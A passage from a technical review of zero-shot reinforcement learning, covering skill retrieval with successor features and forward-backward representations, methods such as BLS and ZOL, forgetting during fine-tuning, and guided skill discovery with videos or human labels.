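In zero-shot use, the agent gets no practice on the new task. Di Ventura and colleagues use the definition from *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* by Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), which requires the agent to act well on a new reward straight after pretraining, without fine-tuning, planning or much computation. The agent therefore needs a rule for turning a reward function into a skill vector.

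Successor features provide such a rule. The agent first learns an encoding $\phi(s)$, a list of numbers that describes each state. It then treats every skill vector $z$ as a task with the reward

$$r_z(s) = \phi(s)^{\top} z,$$

which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. During pretraining, the algorithm draws vectors at random and trains the policy $\pi_z$ to do well on the matching reward. The successor features of a policy are the features it can expect to collect from now on, with later ones counting for less:

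$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

Because every reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of successor features, $Q(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}z$. An agent that knows $\psi^\pi$ can calculate how well the policy $\pi$ would do on a new task without running it.

For a new reward $r$, the experimenter computes the reward of each state in a sample of stored experience and fits the weights by least squares:

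$$\hat z = \arg\min_z\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s)^{\top}z - r(s))^2\big].$$

The agent then runs $\pi_{\hat z}$. If some $z$ reproduces the reward exactly, the reward lies in the span of $\phi$, and a perfectly trained agent will behave optimally. The agent can behave suboptimally for rewards outside the span.

For example, an agent in a house with three rooms, A, B and C, can walk to any room and stay there. The encoding is 1 in A, 0 in B and −1 in C. A is therefore the most rewarding room when $z$ is positive, so the agent goes there, and it goes to C when $z$ is negative.

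| Reward in A, B and C | Stored records from A, B and C | Least-squares $z$ | Where the agent goes | Best room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | A | A |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | No preference | B |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | A | A |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 1, 8 | −0.33 | C | A |

Only the first reward lies in the span. Least squares fails for the reward in room B because no value of $z$ makes B the best room, so the agent never learned to go there. The last two rows have the same reward, also outside the span, and the agent has the right skill in both. With balanced records, it finds that skill. When eight of the ten records come from C, the fit mostly matches C's reward, which makes $z$ negative and sends the agent to a room with half the reward.

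An agent with successor features can also switch between frozen skills without training a controller. In generalised policy improvement, the agent computes at every step the return that each skill would earn from its current position, then takes the action with the highest return. Suppose five rooms stand in a row, and the agent has one skill for walking to the west end and staying there and another for the east end. A new task gives a reward of 1 for every step in either end room, with a discount factor of 0.9. From the room next to the east end, the east skill would earn 9 and the west skill 7.29, so the agent goes east; by symmetry, it goes west from the room next to the west end. Averaged over the five starting rooms, it earns 9.22, while either skill alone would earn 8.39.

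In theory, this procedure does at least as well as the best single skill from every state. But the agent has to evaluate all its skills, so the computation grows with the number of skills. Di Ventura and colleagues reserve the strictest sense of "zero-shot" for methods whose computation doesn't grow this way, such as fitting one $z$ and running its policy.

### Learning the features and the skills together

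With successor features, someone has to decide how the agent learns $\phi$, and that decision limits the rewards it can express. Forward-backward representations avoid a separate choice of features. The agent learns two networks, $F$ and $B$, whose product approximates how much discounted time policy $\pi_z$ will spend in a later state $s^+$, relative to how common that state is in the stored data:

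$$m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s^+).$$

To get the expected return, multiply this by the reward in each later state and average over the data. Since $F$ doesn't depend on $s^+$, it comes out of the average:

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[B(s^+)\,r(s^+)\big].$$

The right-hand average is the skill vector. To retrieve a behaviour, the agent multiplies $B$ by the reward at each stored state and averages the results. If the task is to reach a single state $g$, it can use $B(g)$ as the skill vector.

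With enough dimensions, $F$ and $B$ can represent any reward. In practice their dimensions are limited, and the average still depends on which states are common in the data. Training usually also pushes the features in $B$ to be uncorrelated and equal in scale. When they are, the average equals the least-squares fit, so the agent in the three-room house could make the same mistake.

### Behavioural foundation models

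A behavioural foundation model learns a large family of policies without a task reward, and a new reward is then used to select one of them. These models supply some of the best evidence for surplus skills, because the same frozen networks are tested on many different rewards. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for a half-cheetah agent with a forward-backward representation. With the task vector $z$ inferred by least squares, the agent scored 876 for walking forwards and 985 for walking backwards, out of a maximum of 1,000. If the only test task were walking forwards, walking backwards would be a strong candidate for a surplus skill, although nobody removed it to check whether walking forwards depended on it. The same agent scored only 317 for running in either direction, so it was far from mastering everything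 its body can do.

It is less clear how much of this to credit to a competence reward, because these agents learn their skills from stored experience that another method often collects. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) and *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) both used data that an agent had gathered with RND's curiosity reward. The skill training then turned that experience into behaviour. LEXA divides the work in a similar way between its explorer and achiever.

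The training reward $\phi(s)^{\top}z$ also differs from DIAYN's. The agent practises many made-up tasks and gets no reward for making its skills distinguishable. Still, the two lines of work overlap. Di Ventura and colleagues list APS, one of URLB's three competence-based methods, among the zero-shot methods. They also list HILP, which rewards movement through the encoding in a chosen direction, using the same formula as METRA.

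A larger example is Meta Motivo, which Tirinzoni and colleagues introduced in 2025 to control a simulated humanoid. Each observation contains 358 numbers and each action contains 69. The researchers test it on 45 rewards for behaviours such as crawling, raising its arms and lying on the ground. Its training method, FB-CPR, combines a forward-backward representation with a term that keeps the humanoid's movements close to recordings of people. Jajoo and colleagues explain that the recordings help with exploration, which is very hard for a body like this. Meta Motivo may well have many skills that any short list of tasks would not use, but the recordings helped determine which skills it learned.

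The model can also imitate a recorded movement. At each step it averages $B$ over the next few frames of the recording and uses the result as its skill vector. The skill vector therefore comes from the recording instead of a controller, and the humanoid may change skills at every step.

### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues compared zero-shot methods by dividing the possible loss of return into three parts:

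$$\lVert Q^*_r - Q^{\tilde\pi}_r\rVert \;\le\; C_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{inference}} + C_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{reward}} + C_3\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}.$$

The left-hand side is the gap between the best possible return and the return of the policy the agent retrieves. Inference error arises when the agent can't carry out the retrieval step exactly. Generalised policy improvement has this problem if none of the agent's skills was trained for a reward close to the new one. Reward error is the mismatch between the true reward and the one the agent can express, and approximation error comes from networks that haven't learned their targets perfectly.

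For generalised policy improvement, the reward part of the bound is $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest mismatch in any state. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the multiplier is 40. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mismatch of 0.1 could reduce the return by up to 4, a fifth of the highest possible return of 20. The actual loss can be smaller. In the third row of the three-room table, the mismatch is 0.75 in two rooms, yet the agent still goes to the correct room.

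They measured all three errors in a grid world with 104 squares, which was small enough to compute everything exactly. Adding features reduced the reward error of the methods based on successor features, eventually to zero. But it raised the approximation error of forward-backward representations and universal successor features, two methods in which one function produces the successor features for every $z$. Forward-backward representations had no separate reward error, but their inference error was large. The total error was similar for all the methods, so none avoided the problem.

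These categories don't separate a missing skill from one the agent has but failed to find. With universal successor features there is no inference error by definition, because each $z$ directly determines a policy. The failure on the reward for room B and the failed retrieval of room A would therefore both count as reward error, although a better choice of $z$ could fix only the second. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can freeze the networks and change how the agent chooses $z$. Any improvement must then come from behaviour the agent could already produce.

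### Skills that least squares missed

Tu and colleagues did this with a method called BLS. It starts from the least-squares vector and divides the stored states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$. For tasks that give some reward in most states, $G$ is the top 5 per cent. BLS then adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)^{\top}z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)^{\top}z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s)^{\top}z - \phi(s)^{\top}\hat z)^2\big].$$

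The first two terms raise the predicted reward of the good states and lower that of the others. The last term keeps the predictions close to the original fit, and $\lambda$ sets how close.

In the three-room house with eight records from C, let $G$ contain only room A. If we set $\lambda = 1$ and leave out a rescaling step, the minimum is at about $z = 0.67$. The vector has changed sign, so the agent goes to A. If $\lambda$ is above about 3.1, $z$ stays negative and the agent still goes to C.

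BLS raised the average return on 20 control tasks from 563.3 to 618.7, or by about 10 per cent. Tu and colleagues tested four ways of learning the features, and 18 of the 20 tasks improved when averaged over all four. The results for individual agents show the range of outcomes better. ICVF, in the first row, is another method of learning $\phi$.

| Features and task | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
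| ICVF, point reaching the top right | 87 | 710 |
| Forward-backward, point moving in a square | 397 | 862 |
| HILP, half-cheetah walking | 255 | 651 |
| Forward-backward, walker running | 353 | 333 |
| HILP, point reaching the bottom right | 2 | 0 |

The agent in the first row could reach the top right all along, but judging it by its least-squares score would have led to the conclusion that it couldn't. In the last row, either the agent lacks the skill or BLS also failed to find it.

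The effect was less uniform than the count of 18 tasks makes it look. Eight of the 20 tasks use the simplest body, a single point moving on a plane, and they account for nearly three-quarters of the total gain. The average gain on the walker's four tasks was about 5 points. Poor retrieval therefore explains a large share of the failures on the point tasks and a much smaller share on the walker tasks.

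It mattered more for the humanoid. Across five trained copies of the FB-CPR model, BLS raised the average return from 0.496 of an expert's with least squares to 0.648, and in the main test it improved on least squares in 42 of the 45 tasks. But least squares is a weak baseline for this model. Tirinzoni and colleagues had used a weighted average, in which a state with a reward of 1 gets an extra weight about 150 times that of a state with a reward of 0.5. The weighted average alone scored 0.613, and starting BLS from it raised the score to 0.700, a gain of 14 per cent.

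The clearest case is a test of the same humanoid on 50 target poses. It reached the pose in 14 per cent of attempts when given a vector from least squares, the usual retrieval method, and in 50 per cent when given $B(g)$, the code for the target pose itself. The humanoid's training was the same in both cases, so the usual method had missed most of the poses it could reach. Starting BLS from $B(g)$ gave 52 per cent, but the difference from 50 per cent is within the variation between copies.

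Failed retrieval can also make pretraining look harmful. Tu and colleagues trained HILP agents with different numbers of features to guide an ant through a maze. With least squares, the ant succeeded 74 per cent of the time with 50 features but only 9 per cent with 500. BLS raised the success rate with 500 features to 80 per cent, so the larger encoding had not ruined the skill. URLB's declining scores can't be explained in quite this way, because its agents also trained for 100,000 steps on each task, but the HILP results show that it is risky to infer a lost skill from a low score.

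### Searching for a better vector

ZOL, the method that Asadulaev and colleagues introduced, also leaves the pretrained networks alone. Instead of separating good states from bad ones, it estimates how much reward each candidate $z$ would bring. For every stored state it computes a ratio $w_z$, which compares how often policy $\pi_z$ would visit that state with how often the state appears in the data. It then looks for the vector with the highest value of

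$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[w_z(s,a)\,(r(s,a) - \bar r)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the data, and penalties keep the ratios and $z$ from changing too much. The ratio needs no further training, because $F$ and $B$ already contain an estimate of it.

In the three-room house, the average reward over the ten records is 0.5. A policy that stays in A is in that room ten times as often as in the data, so its ratio is 10 there and 0 elsewhere. Its score is one-tenth of $10 \times (1 - 0.5)$, or 0.5. A policy that stays in C scores 0. With accurate estimates, ZOL would therefore rank staying in A above staying in C, no matter how many records came from C.

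Asadulaev and colleagues illustrated the same point with a ring-shaped world whose data came mostly from near the inner edge. They rewarded regions in the shape of a square, two circles and a cross. The standard method blurred these shapes, while ZOL recovered them from the same networks. Asadulaev and colleagues therefore attributed the blurring to the retrieval step rather than the representation.

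The gains on full benchmarks were smaller. On 16 control tasks, ZOL raised the average return of a forward-backward agent from 592.5 to 627.2. On OGBench, a harder set of tasks that includes mazes and moving objects, its success rate rose from 45 to 47 per cent. Tu and colleagues ran ZOL on a slightly different selection of OGBench tasks and found no average gain. Its success rate was 40.2 per cent, compared with 40.8 for least squares and 44.8 for BLS. These averages hide large differences between tasks. On a task with several household objects, ZOL raised success from 8 to 34 per cent, while BLS reached only 10. On one of the mazes, ZOL lowered it from 70 to 52. BLS had evidently missed skills that ZOL could find, so even the higher average with BLS doesn't measure everything an agent can do.

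ZOL did best with few search steps, and its performance fell slightly when it optimised its estimate too hard. That would make sense if $F$ and $B$ contain errors, since a long search can settle on a vector that scores well on the estimate but not on the task.

Trying vectors out in the environment avoids that problem but brings others. ReLA and LoLA, which Sikchi and colleagues introduced in 2025, adjust $z$ while the agent acts on the new task. According to Jajoo and colleagues, this approach had improved on zero-shot scores by 10 to 40 per cent. But in Tu and colleagues' OGBench test, ReLA scored 20.8 per cent and LoLA 27.7 after 20 episodes of practice, while least squares scored 28.7 with none. BLS scored 35.1. The BLS search takes about a second, but it requires some of the agent's old experience and a way to compute the new reward for it. Tu and colleagues used 10,000 stored steps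 for most bodies and 50,000 for the humanoid. URLB's agents start each task with an empty replay buffer, so none of these offline methods would work under its rules.

### Skills that no vector could retrieve

Agents still fail often even with better retrieval. BLS's average success rate on OGBench tasks was only 35.1 per cent. When the ant had images as input, BLS scored 0 with all five kinds of features on the maze whose data came from exploration. Some of these agents may have a skill that BLS missed, but they more likely lack the skill, because the five kinds of features were trained separately and all failed.

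Jajoo and colleagues worked on the encoding itself. Their method, RLDP, trains $\phi$ by predicting the next few encoded states from the current one and the agent's actions. On its own, this training made the encodings of different states grow more alike, which shrinks the range of rewards that $\phi(s)^{\top}z$ can express. In the three-room house, a second feature that was 1 in B and 0 elsewhere would let the agent learn to go to B. A second feature that nearly copied the first would be almost useless. RLDP therefore adds a penalty,

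$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^{\top}] - I \big\rVert^2,$$

which is zero when the features are uncorrelated and equal in scale. Even a small weight on this penalty improved the agents' scores.

Changing the encoding changed which skills an agent had. With the same stored data and 512 features each, a walker scored 977 for flipping with a forward-backward representation and 493 with RLDP's features. For jumping with Quadruped, however, forward-backward scored 567 and RLDP 733. Features from an untrained network scored 132 for flipping and 191 for jumping. Since the policies learn from rewards built out of $\phi$, an encoding that can't express flipping also gives the agent no reason to practise it. Retrieval may account for part of these differences, because Jajoo and colleagues used the standard fit throughout.

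RLDP's advantage was clearest when the stored data covered few kinds of behaviour. It beat every other method on five of six such tasks, which used half-cheetah, hopper and a two-legged walker. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to how the other methods learn their features. Those methods have to predict where various policies would lead, including policies that take actions absent from the data, and the resulting errors damage the encoding. RLDP predicts only the consequences of actions in the data. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that ZOL also helps little on tasks that require the agent to spend long periods in states the data doesn't cover.

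## How skills are lost, and attempts to learn fewer unneeded ones

An agent's skills all share one network, so fine-tuning can erase skills that the new task doesn't reward, and even some that it requires.

### Forgetting a skill before it is needed

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides the states of a new task into "close" states, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" states, which it reaches only after learning to get through the close ones. In a video game, the first level is close and the later levels are far. Early fine-tuning therefore uses data almost entirely from close states. Because one network produces all the agent's behaviour, these updates also change what it would do in far states, and the agent gets no experience there to correct the damage.

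They describe two conditions that lead to this. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained agent can handle the far states but not the close ones. For example, a robot arm may be able to pick up an object but not open the drawer that contains it. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of a good policy. Its small errors add up, so it seldom gets far and spends its early training correcting mistakes near the start.

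A toy task from the same paper shows the mechanism. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes $o = -c$ on the way out and $o = c$ on the way back, and it steps right with probability $\sigma(wo + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps large negative numbers to nearly 0 and large positive numbers to nearly 1. Pretraining covers only the walk home.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $c = 0.1$ and pretraining ends at $w = -0.5$ and $b = -5$. On the way home the agent steps left 99 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of $b$. Since $b$ has the same effect on both walks, the agent also steps left when it should be fetching the apple. Practice on the outward walk might then move the weights to $w = -1.3$ and $b = 2.9$. The agent now steps right 95 per cent of the time on the way out, but also 94 per cent of the time on the way home. With $c = 2$,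 pretraining could have ended at $w = -2$ and $b = -1$, which already gives the correct behaviour on both walks. Wołczyk and colleagues found less forgetting when $c$ was larger, and more when the apple was farther away.

### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every attempt. Wołczyk and colleagues began with an agent that had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written bot, from 115 billion recorded steps. The agent rarely left the first level.

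| Agent | Average NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Ordinary fine-tuning eliminated the benefit of pretraining, while the best retention technique doubled the pretrained score. Solving NetHack's Sokoban levels, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, is the closest to a surplus skill here. It brings no immediate reward, so an agent under ordinary fine-tuning turns to other strategies and forgets how to solve the levels. The puzzles later unlock valuable equipment, but nothing in the agent's early experience distinguishes this skill from a useless one. Wołczyk and colleagues leave open how an agent could tell which behaviours to keep.

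In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms, researchers pretrained an agent from Room 7 onwards and then fine-tuned it from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 fell until the agent reached that room again, after about 20 million steps, and never fully recovered. With behavioural cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the rate stayed close to its original level.

A robot arm had to finish four jobs in order, and pretraining had taught it the last two. Its success rate on the final job, pushing an object around a wall, fell to zero within 100,000 steps, which is URLB's entire fine-tuning budget. It learned no faster than an arm trained from scratch, whereas an arm fine-tuned with behavioural cloning, a technique for retaining skills, completed all four jobs 80 per cent of the time. When the two familiar jobs came first instead, the arm kept practising them, and ordinary fine-tuning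 worked as well as the retention techniques.

### How an agent can retain what it knows

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to important weights. It adds

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

to the quantity that training minimises, where $\theta_i^*$ is the pretrained value of weight $i$ and $F_i$ estimates how much the pretrained behaviour depends on it. Behavioural cloning protects the behaviour instead of the weights. The experimenter stores states from pretraining, and the agent pays a penalty when its action probabilities there move away from those of the pretrained policy:

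$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[D(\pi^*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the stored set. Kickstarting uses the same penalty on states the agent is currently visiting. With episodic memory, the agent keeps some old experience in its replay buffer; for the robot arm, this took up a tenth of the buffer.

Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where the pretrained agent already behaved sensibly near the start. It failed on the other two tasks because it made the agent imitate a policy that had never learned the close states. Behavioural cloning had the agent rehearse the far states but left it free to change its behaviour in the close ones. On the robot tasks, even 100 stored samples preserved much of the benefit. These techniques require extra computation and either stored data or a copy of the old weights, and they can stop an agent from improving if its pretrained behaviour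 was poor.

### Does this apply to competence-based agents?

Wołczyk and colleagues' agents learned by imitation or from task rewards, so their results don't directly measure what happens to skills learned from a competence reward. The same mechanism should still apply, because it depends on shared weights and on which states the agent visits, not on how it learned its skills. Surplus skills should be more vulnerable to forgetting than the skills in these experiments. The Montezuma agent eventually returned to Room 7 and relearned part of what it had lost, but an agent fine-tuned to run may never need to crawl again.

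A skill vector could protect some skills from being forgotten. In the apple task, the agent forgot less when its behaviour depended strongly on the observation. Similarly, if a network responds strongly to $z$, fine-tuning might change its running skill without much effect on crawling. An experiment could test this by fine-tuning a METRA agent on one task, then giving it the other skill vectors again and measuring which of the old skills still work. Protecting those skills by behavioural cloning would require rehearsing each one with its own vector.

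Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) partly tested this with closely related agents in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*. They started from the skill chosen by zero-shot retrieval and adapted it to the task. Some methods changed all the actor's weights, while others, including ReLA and LoLA, froze the actor and adjusted only the skill vector, which has a few hundred numbers instead of millions. Changing all the weights caused much larger initial drops in performance, and the FB-CPR humanoid completely unlearned its starting behaviour within a few steps and didn't recover quickly. Adjusting the vector improved the humanoid's return by 40 to 50 per cent. They measured only performance on the task in training, not the agent's other skills. But if full fine-tuning can ruin the behaviour it is meant to improve, unrewarded skills in the same network are unlikely to be safe,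 whereas freezing the actor preserves them all.

Some systems forget more than others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in language models and robot models. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. Models forgot more when the KL divergence between their new and old policies, measured on the new task, was larger, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the old policy. The paper compares two kinds of training, so a smaller agent could still forget heavily.

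*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) similarly reports that large robot models forgot little if they kept a small replay buffer, and that brief fine-tuning restored skills they seemed to have lost. By contrast, URLB's agents have small networks, and the experimenters empty the buffer. According to *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), deleting the pretraining data can itself make an agent rapidly lose its abilities.

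A skill can also become inaccessible without disappearing. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) tracked language models as they trained on a new task. Within 18 training steps, each model scored zero on an earlier task when given only the request. When also given the correct "skill address", which identified the skill to use, the models still scored between 37 and 83 per cent after 126 steps. Similarly, a walker that seems to have forgotten how to crawl might need only the right skill vector.

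### The cost of a large collection

Keeping every skill has a price of its own. In work published between 1988 and 1990, Steven Minton studied programs that solved problems by search and stored routines from past solutions. The stored routines could make a program slower, because it had to keep checking whether any of them applied. This became known as the utility problem. A routine is worth keeping only if

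$$\text{saving per use} \times \text{frequency of use} > \text{cost of checking}.$$

A surplus skill is never needed on the test tasks, so it has only drawbacks there. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) found a related effect in reinforcement learning, where additional options (ready-made routines) could hinder an agent's learning.

An example shows how the balance depends on the later tasks. Suppose there are 100 possible tasks and each skill solves a different one. The agent tries its skills in random order and can tell after one episode whether a skill works. If none does, the agent spends another 100 episodes learning the task from scratch. With $N$ skills, finding the right one takes $(N+1)/2$ episodes on average. The table gives the average number of episodes per task.

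| Number of skills | Later tasks are always among the four that the first four skills solve | Later task is equally likely to be any of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 99.9 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 98.1 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 87.8 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

Having 96 extra skills makes the search about 20 times as long for the four familiar tasks, but halves the effort for tasks drawn from the whole pool. The search grows much faster if the agent has to combine skills. An agent with four skills can form 256 four-step sequences, while one with 20 can form 160,000.

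An agent can fit a skill vector to a reward instead of trying its skills one by one, although this can pick the wrong skill. A larger collection also leaves less practice time for each skill. Two million steps of pretraining would give each of four skills 500 episodes, but each of 100 skills only 20, although practice on one skill may help with others.

### Skills that could do damage

Some unneeded skills are dangerous as well as wasteful. Laskin, Liu and colleagues thought CIC's exploratory behaviour would probably break a real robot, and the URLB paper warned that unsupervised training could produce policies that don't match what people intend. The intrinsic rewards don't penalise damage. METRA rewards an agent for covering distance, whether it runs or rolls. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained Quadruped with METRA, and it mostly learned to roll.

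Their alternative, DoDont, learns from short videos which kinds of movement to encourage. The standard set has four "Do" videos and four "Don't" videos. A network learns to distinguish the two, and its output $\hat p(s,s')$ for a movement multiplies METRA's reward:

$$r = \hat p(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top} z.$$

If the network gives 0.9 to a running step and 0.1 to a rolling one, running earns nine times the reward for the same progress through the encoding. The agent still has to travel in the direction $z$ specifies, so it can learn many variations of the approved behaviour. When the videos showed running in only a few directions, Quadruped learned to run in all directions. Even with a single video of each kind, it learned to move in several directions.

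In another test, Kim and colleagues treated the left side of the environment as hazardous and used videos of movement to the right as the Do's, the examples of desired behaviour. METRA explored both sides, while DoDont covered the safe side and avoided the hazardous one. But a hand-written rule that multiplied the reward by 1 on the safe side and 0 on the hazardous side did better than DoDont. Videos were more useful when the unwanted behaviour was hard to describe. For half-cheetah, a hand-written reward that favoured running and penalised flipping worked poorly because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty.

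DoDont was also tested on agents that learn from stored data and retrieve skills without further training. Across 32 combinations of task and data set, its average return was about 516, compared with 470 for HILP, the method it modified. But the Do videos showed the test tasks themselves, so the gain shows that DoDont prepares agents better for tasks someone has already chosen. For the simulated bodies, the videos came from expert agents trained on the task reward for more than two million steps, so the tasks had to be solved before the new agent could learn which skills to prefer.

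### Labels and constraints

Human feedback can guide an agent without expert demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) introduces a method called SRSD. A person watches short clips of the agent and labels each one with a category, such as running or jumping, or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. SRSD adds a reward for recognisably relevant behaviour to CIC-style rewards for exploration and distinguishable skills. Part of each skill vector specifies the category, which prevents the agent from putting all its skills into the easiest one.

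For the simulated bodies, a program supplied up to 1,400 labels based on the test tasks' own rewards. When clips were chosen at random, it labelled only 15 per cent of them relevant for Quadruped and 2 per cent for Hopper. Some of the other clips may have shown surplus skills and others only flailing, since the label "irrelevant" covers both. SRSD therefore used its predictor to select clips, which raised the relevant share above half for every body. After fine-tuning, SRSD was more likely than not to beat each comparison method on a randomly chosen task.

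Hussonnois and colleagues attribute much of this success to a smaller search. When SRSD chose a skill to fine-tune, it sampled only from the relevant ones, which removes most of the searching in the example with 100 tasks. In a small test with real people, co-authors of the paper gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for a point moving around a room. They disagreed with the simulated labels 30 per cent of the time, but the resulting skills looked similar.

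Other methods set a condition the agent must satisfy. Hussonnois and colleagues describe an earlier framework for safe skill discovery in which the user defines constraints before training. SMERL, which Kim and colleagues include in their comparison, rewards diversity only when the agent's return is within a set margin of the best known return. When DoDont's video network supplied the task reward, SMERL's agents avoided dangerous movements but learned little else, and mostly stood upright near the starting point. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SMERL's reward for distinguishable skills.

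### Relevance now or readiness later

Guidance improves results on foreseen tasks by reducing practice on everything else, so it tends to remove surplus skills along with useless and harmful ones. How much it removes depends on what the guidance specifies. Quadruped could still learn to run in every direction when guided by videos of running, and a rule against entering one side of a room does not restrict the agent's gaits. A list of categories that matches the test tasks is much more restrictive. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that SRSD learns only skills that people find meaningful, and consider this desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour.

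Another way to avoid unneeded skills is to learn them during the task. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent called Wayfarer learns its options while playing, from the experience its own choices in the game produce. That should keep the options relevant, but an agent that learns this way has no skills ready for its first task.

People differ on which skills are unwanted. Kim and colleagues used videos of flipping as Don'ts for half-cheetah, whereas Hussonnois and colleagues present a half-cheetah backflip as an example of a relevant skill, and URLB tests its walker on flipping. An agent that had learned never to flip would be safer on a real robot but less prepared for URLB's test. Neither Kim's nor Hussonnois's group measured how much their guidance lowers scores on tasks outside the approved list. That would require testing guided and unguided agents on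 tasks that nobody had used to choose the videos or labels.
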